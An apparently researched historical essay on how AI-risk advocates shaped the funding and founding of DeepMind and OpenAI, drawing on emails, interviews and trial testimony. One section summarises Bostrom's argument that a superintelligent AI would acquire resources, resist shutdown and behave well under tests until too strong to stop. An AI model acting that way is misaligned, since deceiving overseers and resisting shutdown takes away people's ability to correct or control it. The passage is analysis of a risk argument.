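Tallinn is a much clearer case. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he doubted the danger of AI until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in March 2009. He has said that his fund missed DeepMind's first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

In May 2011 Tallinn spoke by phone with Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell and was sceptical of the Singularity Institute. They edited the transcript together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn said that the institute had been the first to alert him to the problem, and put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits". He compared himself to a man with a terminal disease looking for a cure. He wanted many more research groups that cared about safety, "be they commercial or not", and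 knew of between two and five. He did not name DeepMind, but it plainly fitted the description, as a start-up whose founders worried about safety.

Dario Amodei was on the same call, ten years before he co-founded Anthropic. Tallinn had said that working on AI safety was like trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei replied that nobody understood the situation well enough for that comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or the actions people associated with defusing it might be "the ones most likely to set off the bomb". Critics now make a charge close to this against the advocates, and against Amodei.

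Tallinn later told Semafor that his philosophy was "to displace money that doesn't care". This works only if someone else would have bought his shares. Otherwise, his money paid for extra research and brought AGI a little closer. When Thiel invested in 2010, hardly anyone else was willing. By the later rounds DeepMind had other backers, including the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing's venture fund, so Tallinn's claim to have displaced other money is more plausible. But a 1% stake gives an investor little control. Semafor says he was also on DeepMind's board. Even so, in 2023, after the companies he had funded declined to sign the letter asking for a moratorium, he told the site that "Plan A failed".

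Musk invested in DeepMind soon after a conversation with Hassabis in 2012. Musk argued that a colony on Mars would give people a refuge if AI went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. In June 2014, Musk told CNBC that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could turn out to be dangerous, and not to make a return.

Hassabis's warning to Musk is the nearest thing in DeepMind's early history to a warning that directly produced an investment, and it came from the head of the company. Musk was already worried enough about AI to have an escape plan, so Hassabis only had to persuade him that Mars would not protect him. Musk explained the investment about two years later, but before he had a rival laboratory to promote.

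### The sale to Google

Musk's attempt to keep watch may have backfired. According to Mallaby, he bragged about DeepMind to Google co-founder Larry Page, which possibly helped prompt Google to buy it. DeepMind's software had also learned to play Atari games by then. Musk tried to buy the company himself. Hassabis was not eager to sell, but he disliked raising money and the company was running short of it. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after concluding that Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Press reports put the price at between $400 million and $650 million.

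The founders attached two conditions to the sale to Google. According to Metz, Google could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and it had to set up an independent board to oversee the ethics and safety of any AGI the company built. Mallaby describes Suleyman as the founder keenest to press Google for such a board. Few companies for sale would use their bargaining power to get such conditions, so this is good evidence that the founders' concern about risk affected their decisions as well as what they said.

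The board accomplished much less than its supporters hoped. It met at Musk's company SpaceX in 2015, with Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman among the guests. Both men soon backed OpenAI. Hassabis believed they had pretended to act in good faith while listening to DeepMind's plans, then used those plans against him. Mallaby tells the story largely from Hassabis's side. If Hassabis was right, a meeting intended to make AGI safer helped create his main competitor.

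### Could DeepMind have found the money elsewhere?

Hassabis had wanted to build AI long before he met the advocates. As a teenager he helped design the video game *Theme Park*, in which the computer controls crowds of visitors. He later took a doctorate in neuroscience, partly to learn how brains do what he wanted machines to do. Mallaby says Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd, though he shared its assumption that a single project would have the best chance of making superintelligence safe. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to finish the work.

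Hassabis was already committed and Legg had been convinced by 2003 at the latest, so the advocates could add only money and contacts in 2010. Both were scarce then, and DeepMind would quite likely have started smaller or later without the advocates. But if AI was mainstream enough to bore Thiel by late 2012, a founder as persuasive as Hassabis could probably have raised money by then from people who had never heard of Yudkowsky. A rough guess, then, is that the advocates brought the company forward by perhaps two or three years. Their effect on AI as a whole was presumably smaller, because university researchers were making progress on neural networks without DeepMind's help.

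Yudkowsky's own judgement is harsher. Some of his readers, paraphrasing from memory, say he admitted that his main achievement was interesting people in AI and helping DeepMind and OpenAI get started, and that by his own standards this made matters much worse. In public he has put more of the blame on Musk. He thinks Musk's launch of OpenAI destroyed a growing spirit of cooperation among the people who took AGI seriously.

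Others who followed these events think Yudkowsky is too hard on himself. Ten years earlier, one of them had expected AGI to come from the finance industry or from a large technology company with no interest in the danger. Compared with that, a field led by DeepMind and OpenAI looked like a clear improvement, and Yudkowsky had helped bring it about. But Google was one of those bad alternatives, and it has owned DeepMind since 2014. A defender can answer that Google at least acquired founders who had thought about the danger, and that Legg went on to lead an AGI safety team there. This defence works only if people like Legg made Google more careful by enough to outweigh whatever DeepMind did to speed it up.

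## What did technology executives take from Bostrom's "Superintelligence"?

Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014, about six months after Google bought DeepMind. Within a year Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman had all praised it. By then Musk had already invested in AI companies and Altman had written about AGI, so the book did not introduce either of them to the subject, though it could have changed what they thought was at stake.

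### Bostrom's argument

The book opens with a fable, which The Independent's *What is superintelligence?* retells. Some sparrows decide to steal an owl's egg and raise the chick as their servant. A few want to work out how to tame an owl first, but the others put all their effort into finding an egg. Bostrom left the story unfinished because he thinks humanity is still looking for the egg.

He called the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff". A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought the slow kind was the least likely. His reasoning rests on a simple ratio, in which *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, and *R* is how hard it is to improve:

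d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

While people do the work of improving an AI system, the design effort applied to it (*O*) rises slowly. Once the system does most of that work itself, *O* rises in proportion to the system's intelligence (*I*). If the difficulty of improving the system (*R*) stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If *R* falls because a smarter system finds its next improvement easier, intelligence grows even faster. The argument's weak point is that nobody had measured *R*, which might rise once the system had used up the easy improvements.

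The faster the takeoff, the more it matters who is first. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. If a takeoff lasted decades, a rival that far behind could copy the leader's discoveries and catch up. If it lasted a week, a rival only a few months behind would still be working on human-level AI when the leader reached superintelligence. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let one project dominate the world.

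The winners would benefit only if they controlled their AI, and Bostrom spent much of the book on why they might fail to. He argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. He considered ways to restrict what the system could do, such as keeping it off the internet, and ways to shape its goals, and he found serious faults in all of them. Passing tests would not prove that a system was safe, because a clever enough one might behave well until it was too strong to stop.

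Bostrom worried about the kind of race he had modelled with Armstrong and Shulman. He advised projects to agree early to collaborate, while nobody knew who would win. He also wanted developers to accept that superintelligence should be built only for the benefit of all humanity, and suggested that companies promise in advance to share any astronomically large profits.

A reader who accepted the whole argument would try to join forces with competitors or persuade them to go slowly. But Bostrom had also given ambitious people an excellent reason to want to be first, and a reader could accept that part while hoping to solve the control problem along the way. Others may have been most struck by how soon advanced AI could arrive. The first item in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, by the British entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, is that surveys of experts gave human-level machines a 50% chance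 of arriving by 2040. Hogarth went on to invest in many AI start-ups, and in 2023 he became chair of the British government's AI taskforce.

### Musk

On 3 August 2014, Musk tweeted that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second post that day, he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said this was increasingly probable. (A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.) *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced both posts.

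Musk already feared AI before he read Bostrom's book, and that fear had led him to invest in DeepMind. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk*, he had also put money into Vicarious, a San Francisco start-up that hoped to match human vision, language and motor control. He says he had decided as a student that AI was one of five things that would most affect humanity's future. Until he read the book, he had bought shares in AI companies, but his next large contribution went to safety research.

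Musk did not adopt Bostrom's view of strategy, however. By December 2015, when he and Altman announced OpenAI, he was saying that many AIs were probably better than a few. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared this view with Bostrom's worry about a fast takeoff. Spreading AI widely could create a balance of power if systems improved gradually, but not if one system could outgrow all the others within days. In that case, openness would mainly help careless developers catch up with careful ones.

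### The Puerto Rico conference

Musk's gift came out of a conference held in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with existential risk. About 80 people attended, including Musk and DeepMind's three founders. The organisers kept the press out and promised that nobody would share a participant's remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015). The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Bostrom spoke about research on making superintelligence safe.

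In *2015*, the charity's review of its year, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that "essentially everyone" there had signed an open letter by the end. This is the organisers' own assessment, but the list of signatories supports much of it. Thousands of people eventually signed, including Hassabis, Shane Legg, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, the Founders Fund partner Luke Nosek and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia.

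The executives had signed a letter so mild that they could keep hiring as fast as before. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for more research on making AI do what people want. It did not mention superintelligence or extinction, and it held out the hope of eradicating disease and poverty. It also noted, without complaint, that even small improvements in AI were now worth large sums and attracted more investment.

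Musk announced his $10 million donation at the end of the conference. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him explaining that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and that he agreed. Most of the money was for technical research, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015). Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 of them, using money from Musk and Open Philanthropy. Bostrom's institute and the Cambridge centre received £1 million between them, according to *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015).

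The grants are the best evidence that warnings in this period led to funding for safety work. But the conference also made it more respectable for mainstream researchers to discuss very advanced AI, and brought them together with rich people who shared that interest. Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, signed the letter, and in June he spoke at the institute's dinner in San Francisco alongside Jaan Tallinn. By December he had left Google to lead research at OpenAI, which Musk backed. There is no evidence that the letter or the dinner caused the move, but the institute was introducing researchers to donors much as the Singularity Summit had when DeepMind was looking for money.

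### Gates

On 28 January 2015, Gates told Reddit users that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) quotes the rest of his answer. He expected machines to do many jobs before they became superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well". He thought the danger would come a few decades later, which gave him no reason to stop AI development soon.

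Two months later Gates and Musk appeared together at the Boao Forum, a business conference in China. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, in which releasing energy is easy and containing it is hard, and said people should put "vastly more effort" into safety than into advancing AI. Gates said he took the risk just as seriously and would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book, according to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge"*. He also called the Future of Life Institute's research programme "absolutely fantastic" (Tegmark 2015, *Gates & Musk discuss AI*).

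Their host was Robin Li, the chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu. That month Li had proposed a project called "China Brain", in which the government, particularly the army, would help make China a world leader in AI. Asked about the project, Gates said it was "fantastic that China is stepping up to fund more basic research", according to the South China Morning Post's *Bill Gates tells China learn Japan's mistakes when it comes innovation*. Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read* reported that in June 2016 he recommended Bostrom's book again and called AI "the holy grail" of computer science.

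Gates evidently believed the warning but was still excited about the technology. He could easily hold both views because he thought the danger was decades away. There is little sign that the book changed what he did. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, while Gates was still on Microsoft's board, but he no longer ran the company, and his interest in the book is poor evidence of why Microsoft invested.

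### Altman

Altman published a short blog post called "AI" in February 2014, five months before *Superintelligence* came out. He wrote that AGI probably wouldn't work, but that most people were too pessimistic about it, and that if it did work it would be the biggest development in the history of technology. He said almost nothing about danger. Start-up investors think this way about any long shot with an enormous payoff, and Altman was about to take over Y Combinator, which funds start-ups.

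Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, traces the post to Altman's conversations with Thiel about DeepMind's progress. If she is right, news of that progress helped interest Altman in AGI before he could have read Bostrom's book. Given these dates, the book did not convert him, but the advocates still played a part, because Thiel had met DeepMind's founders through Yudkowsky.

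Bostrom's book may have persuaded Altman to fear advanced AI. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), written a year after "AI", he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and the book "the best thing I've seen on this topic". Several of his points match Bostrom's. He wrote that a machine could wipe people out without hating them, just as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria ill. He also expected that a machine would have a reason to survive under many different goals, and that progress might look slow and then "go vertical".

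In the second post he called for governments to regulate the technology. He wanted a new agency to monitor progress, and he wanted companies to show it periodically what their systems could do. He suggested that past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection and get human approval for each round of self-improvement. He also wanted "lots of funding" for groups that followed the rules. He wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happened with the first superhuman machine would be very important.

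Altman made Bostrom's point about the first project but drew a different lesson from it. Bostrom wanted the competitors to collaborate, while Altman wanted the right ones to win and did not propose that they merge or share the benefits. His plan gives any reader who considers himself one of the good guys a reason to start a laboratory.

Altman had other influences besides Bostrom. In *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, he thanks Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and "especially" Dario Amodei for reading drafts. In a footnote, he says neural networks had done better than he expected. One of his examples, software that beat people at video games it had never seen, fits DeepMind's Atari system. So by early 2015 advocates were advising him directly, and working systems had also impressed him. The posts do not show which of these influences mattered most.

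Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than a hundred people around Altman for the New Yorker, suggest a less flattering explanation. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow says Altman was optimistic about technology in general until he noticed that AI leaders, including Musk, were becoming apocalyptic. The researchers best able to build advanced AI were frightened too, and Marantz says Altman had to tell them he was just as scared in order to recruit them.

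The 2015 posts fit this account, but they also fit a sincere change of mind. Altman called for a regulator before he had an AI company, although he sought Musk's help to start one only a few months later. If he adopted the warning because it persuaded others, the advocates still influenced him by convincing the people whose money and talent he needed.

### Those who rejected the argument

Other technology leaders disagreed with the argument. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg said that people who talked up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". Larry Page disagreed for a different reason. He thought digital life might be a natural next step in evolution, and accused Musk of prejudice in favour of his own species.

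LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, had signed the Puerto Rico letter, but he rejected Bostrom's main premise. In a 2019 article in Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine would have it only if someone built it in. Bostrom had tried to answer this objection in the book, where a machine with no urge to dominate still seizes resources because they are useful for whatever goals it has. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft also signed the letter, and in the same month said he "fundamentally" did not believe AI posed any great risk, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*.

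All of these men's companies invested heavily in AI. Facebook set up LeCun's laboratory in December 2013, Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and Baidu hired Ng that May as it expanded its research in Silicon Valley. All three decisions came before the book, which shows that large companies could spend freely on AI without Bostrom's help. His argument also did not stop them once they had heard it. The DeepMind purchase only partly supports the first point, because earlier advocates had helped create the company.

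### Oxford's account of the book's influence

The University of Oxford made the fullest official claim for the book in *AI*, a case study it submitted to a national assessment of research in 2021. British universities receive public money based partly on such assessments, and a quarter of the marks in that round were for impact outside academia. Universities therefore write case studies to show that their research had large and welcome effects, and have no reason to ask what would have happened without the research or to look for harm.

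Oxford reported that *Superintelligence* had sold more than 250,000 copies and been translated into 31 languages. It also wrote that the book had "reached over 7,000,000 people". That figure seems to be the total views of Bostrom's TED talk, which the university gives as 4.8 million on TED's website and 2.2 million on YouTube. Oxford correctly calls the book a New York Times bestseller, though its ranking was modest. It was 17th on the newspaper's list of science books for August 2014, according to Wikipedia's article *Superintelligence*.

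The strongest evidence in the case study concerns philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had committed almost $115 million since 2015 to projects on the risks of advanced AI. In 2016, when the decision was still recent, its chief executive named the book as one of the things that had persuaded him the risk was important. The total presumably includes the 2017 grant to OpenAI, so some of the funding the book encouraged went to a frontier laboratory.

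Oxford took credit for some effects that would worry a critic, though it did not claim that the book had inspired any AI company. After Bostrom testified to a House of Lords committee, the committee recommended more funding for doctoral places in AI and machine learning, and Oxford listed this as a success. Oxford also predicted that the new interest in AI safety would "give rise to further technological development".

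### Was it a mistake to publish?

Some people who share Bostrom's fears now think he should not have published the book in 2014, or at least not for a general audience. Specialists could have discussed the control problem in academic journals, where few entrepreneurs would have seen it. A popular book reached ambitious people with money, who could ignore its advice about collaboration. They also think he ran this risk too early, when most of the industry did not take superintelligence seriously and was in no hurry to build it.

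Defenders of the book reply that because most AI researchers dismissed the subject, a discussion confined to academic journals would have attracted few of them and hardly any donors. They also doubt that silence would have kept Musk out of AI. He was interested in it long before 2014, and without the book he might have started a laboratory that put less emphasis on safety.

This last reply is right about the dates, but it weakens the case for the book as well as the case against it. If Musk was going to act on his fear of AI anyway, Bostrom deserves little blame for OpenAI and little credit for the $10 million. The evidence that the book changed a decision is stronger for Open Philanthropy than for any founder. The best case against publication probably concerns Altman, who was already interested in AGI but seems to have come to see it as urgent in the year he read the book.

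Bostrom has become more open to building superintelligence, which makes the question of whether his warnings encouraged the race less painful for him. In a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he weighed the risk of building it against the deaths it might prevent, since disease and ageing will kill everyone now alive if nothing changes. He compared building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Under some of his assumptions, people alive today would do best to launch it immediately even if the chance of catastrophe were as high as 95%.

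In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, found the paper reckless. He objected that it leaves out future generations, whose interests Bostrom had spent much of his career defending, and does not address whether people would consent to the gamble. Bostrom acknowledges the first omission and leaves it for later work. If only people now alive counted, and his calculations were right, a book that brought superintelligence forward by a few years might have benefited them.

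## Why did OpenAI's founders say they were starting it?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Musk sued the company in 2024, and the case made many of the founders' private emails public. A forum user collected them as *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The emails are the best evidence of the founders' reasons, but the two sides chose what to release. OpenAI (2024) published some of them to show that Musk had once wanted a for-profit company.

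### The message of 25 May 2015

Altman wrote to Musk about three months after publicly calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He said he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He gave no argument for this, although the rest of the message depends on it. He also did not ask whether anyone could delay AI, which would be easier than stopping it and would have given people more time to work on safety.

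Altman added that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". This is the race argument, but Altman did not say what was wrong with Google. Musk hardly needed an explanation, since he had tried to buy DeepMind and lost it to Google the year before.

Altman then asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, should begin "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology so that it belonged to the world, and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. The project, he said, would obviously comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

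Altman's email to Musk ties the founding of a frontier laboratory to the belief that AI is dangerous more closely than any other document does, but it is also a sales pitch. Altman wanted Musk's money and name, and Musk was famous for fearing AI and had a grievance against Google. The danger of AI and the need for an alternative to Google were therefore the obvious points to lead with, whatever Altman's own motives were. This makes the email better evidence of what he thought would persuade Musk than of why he wanted to start the lab.

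### The June plan

A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would try to build "the first general AI" and use it to give individuals more power, which he thought was the safest version of the future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View. Their extra pay would come from shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that it would not depend on what kind of AI they built.

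Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The plan avoided control by Google, but it would have left some very large decisions to five rich men from the technology industry.

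In the same email, Altman discussed a public letter on AI regulation, which he and Musk had evidently talked about before. He advised waiting for the laboratory "to get going" before he released it, and offered to leave Musk's name off. Although he had wanted governments to slow down careless developers in his blog posts, he privately proposed starting a new competitor before asking for regulation.

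Some of the concern about safety made it into the plans for OpenAI's bylaws and contracts. In November, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' contracts would mention this. Musk's reply was about corporate structure. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, and thought an ordinary corporation with a parallel non-profit would probably work better.

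### A billion dollars

On 22 November Greg Brockman, OpenAI's future chief technology officer, sent Musk a draft of the public announcement. Musk wanted to announce much more than $100 million in funding "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He suggested $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not.

The announcement, reproduced in full in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), reported $1 billion in commitments but said OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. The $1 billion figure was meant to make a new laboratory look like a serious rival. By February, according to an index of trial exhibits in The Tech Emails Files, Altman was asking Musk for $20 million a year for three years. Musk eventually gave at least $38 million.

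Three days before the launch, Musk reminded Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In early drafts of the announcement, the founders admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, but in the published version they described the work as "difficult" instead. They gave the danger of AI half a sentence, saying it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and did not mention extinction.

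Having a good cause helped OpenAI compete for researchers with companies that paid far more. In February 2016, when OpenAI was offering new researchers a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, Brockman listed the competing pay. One candidate was making $800,000 a year at Facebook, and another about $765,000 at Google, mostly in stock. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, had received a verbal offer from Facebook of around $1.25 million.

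On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind planned to make counteroffers to the whole team. He told Musk the researchers were saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side, but he still raised everyone's pay by $100,000 the next day. The researchers had other reasons to join, including the freedom to publish and the chance to work with each other. But if a sense of moral purpose persuaded even a few of them to accept lower pay, concern about AI reduced the cost of building it.

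### DeepMind as the enemy

Musk's fear of DeepMind grew after OpenAI's launch. On 19 February 2016 he told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Two days later, Brockman asked him how far to go in matching other companies' salaries. Musk's reply is one of the few emails that connect fear and spending so directly. He told Brockman to go higher, writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

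Musk's description of DeepMind's philosophy was a hostile version of Hassabis's actual belief that a single project had the best chance of making superintelligence safe. Both men thought the first such system might dominate the world. Hassabis therefore wanted the best researchers on one team, while Musk wanted a second team.

Musk also had a personal quarrel with Hassabis. Mallaby writes that Musk was bitter about his failed bid for DeepMind and called Hassabis an evil genius, citing a video game of that name that Hassabis had once worked on. Hassabis, in turn, believed that Musk and Reid Hoffman had used what they heard at the SpaceX safety meeting to help a rival.

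The emails weaken that accusation, because by May Altman had already proposed beating Google to AGI and did not need DeepMind's plans to give him the idea. But Musk had agreed to Altman's plan by 24 June, so if the meeting came after that, he attended as a partner in a competing project.

Larry Page was the other target. Musk has often said that Page called him a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side against digital life. If Musk told Altman this in early 2015, it would help explain why Altman felt no need to say why someone other than Google should be first.

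### The trial

On 28 April 2026, Musk told a federal jury in Oakland that OpenAI exists because of that insult. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his account of a 2015 meeting at which Page predicted an AI utopia and Musk decided that Page was not taking the risks seriously. Musk also testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had all the money, computers and talent (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). The argument with Page may well have hardened Musk's views, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Musk had already feared AI for years and Altman proposed the laboratory.

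Altman testified on 12 May that the founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He then described Musk as that person, saying Musk had at first wanted 90% of the shares in a for-profit OpenAI. When his co-founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Altman said, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. KTVU's *Live updates* reported the testimony.

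Each man recalled the founding in the way that best suited his case. Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages for the betrayal of a charity, so he needed to show that OpenAI's original purpose was charitable. Altman's account was that the founders had wanted to prevent one-man rule, which would justify their refusal to give Musk control. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* concluded that neither side had offered a reassuring story. By then Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

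These are good reasons to trust the emails more than the testimony. The testimony agrees with the emails in places, but that is weak confirmation, because both men knew their old messages were in evidence and that opposing lawyers would point out any contradiction.

The verdict does not settle the matter either, because neither the jury nor Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to decide why anyone started OpenAI. She told the lawyers early on that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

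Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, gave some of the more useful testimony because he described what Musk told the whole staff at a February 2018 meeting about Musk's departure. Musk said he would pursue AGI elsewhere, and it sounded to Achiam as if he wanted to build it very fast because he worried that someone else would do the wrong thing with it. When Achiam told him this was unsafe, Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei, who still worked at OpenAI, later gave Achiam a golden trophy of a jackass inscribed with a tribute to his concern for safety. Achiam's stake in OpenAI is worth more than $50 million, so he is hardly neutral, but many other people heard the exchange and could dispute his account.

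### What were they afraid of?

The founders wrote much more about who would control AGI than about whether anyone could control it. In April 2016, after a reporter asked Musk to respond to criticism from Mark Zuckerberg, Musk told an aide that it was wise to be cautious and ensure that no one company or person controlled AI's power. "That is why we created OpenAI," he wrote. In a September 2017 letter to Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and said that Musk himself might too. The letter is in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

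Fear of extinction is harder to find in these messages, but it is there. Altman wondered whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, presumably because he saw a reason to stop it, and the proposed bylaw was plainly meant for a catastrophe. Both men had also warned publicly about extinction. But the plan they agreed on was meant to prevent a monopoly. A second laboratory might keep Google from ruling the world, but it would do nothing by itself to make a superintelligence obey its builders.

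Even the fear of monopoly probably owed something to the risk advocates. The founders spoke of dictatorship because they thought AGI might give its owner overwhelming power, as Bostrom had argued in the book both co-chairs admired. People do not usually speak that way about a company that leads in search engines or cloud storage. The founders acted on the part of Bostrom's argument that gave them a reason to hurry. DeepMind's progress had also impressed them, and Musk's rivalry with Hassabis might have been enough to make him want his own laboratory.

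Ambition is the hardest motive to measure, because an ambitious founder and a frightened one would both want to be first. Brockman testified that Musk had said people needed to know he was in charge. In their 2017 letter, Brockman and Sutskever also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that the hope of a financial return had also influenced their own decisions. Anyone reading Altman's emails now is unlikely to work out his motives, since his closest colleagues could not do so after almost two years.

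### "Should AI Be Open?"

The first criticism was of OpenAI's promise to share its work. At the launch, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether sharing it would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, just as most people restrain criminals, and that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone.

Six days later, Scott Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex that the founders were worried about the wrong danger. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the easier job, so Dr. Good can win only with better researchers and a long lead. If Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing, so whoever is most careless sets the pace.

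Alexander also asked what future the founders were trying to prevent. He preferred constitutional government to rule by Google, but he thought rule by Google would be far less bad than the destruction of the human race. People in the field had told him that several teams were already moving faster than anyone had expected, and he wondered whether OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who could see no safer way to keep up. His account suggests that OpenAI joined a race that had already begun.

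On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarised Alexander's argument fairly and largely accepted it. As the field got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup".

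So three weeks after Altman had promised to share everything, the founders agreed in private that they would eventually stop. They may not have been deceiving anyone at the launch, since Altman's June plan had already mentioned deciding what to publish and what to keep back. By March, Brockman was telling a fact-checker for Wired that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Bostrom took a similar position in his paper on openness, where he judged the short-term effects mostly good and the long-term ones complicated. But Sutskever, who had been asked about openness, did not address the other worry, that a new competitor would make everyone hurry even if it published nothing.

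### "OpenAI makes humanity less safe"

Ben Hoffman took up that worry in 2017, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that DeepMind had a comfortable lead before OpenAI came along, and could have stopped to check its work if it seemed close to something dangerous. In his view, a credible rival took that time away and made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone. Each team has more reason to trust itself than the other, so each may rush out a system it is unsure of for fear that the other will do so first.

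This is close to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a lone team has no rival to beat and so no reason to skimp on safety. But DeepMind was never alone, because Facebook and other parts of Google were also spending heavily on AI. Hoffman's argument is strongest if those teams were not trying to build AGI, or were too far behind to worry Hassabis.

Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was on the path to superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would do harm by drawing money and talented people away from long-term alignment research. His view of the laboratories now looks wrong, which makes the argument about racing more important than it seemed then. Hoffman had talked to many people worried about AI risk, and said that none of them would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion.

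Yudkowsky was harsher in a remark quoted on the site Quotewise. He recalled a conference about the looming risk of AI disaster and said that OpenAI, "basically the worst possible way of doing anything", came out of it. He said the founders had worried that secret elites might get AI, when the real problem was that "nobody knows how to build the thing". The emails support his account of what worried them most. His claim is weaker if he means that the conference produced OpenAI, because Altman's proposal came months later and was about Google.

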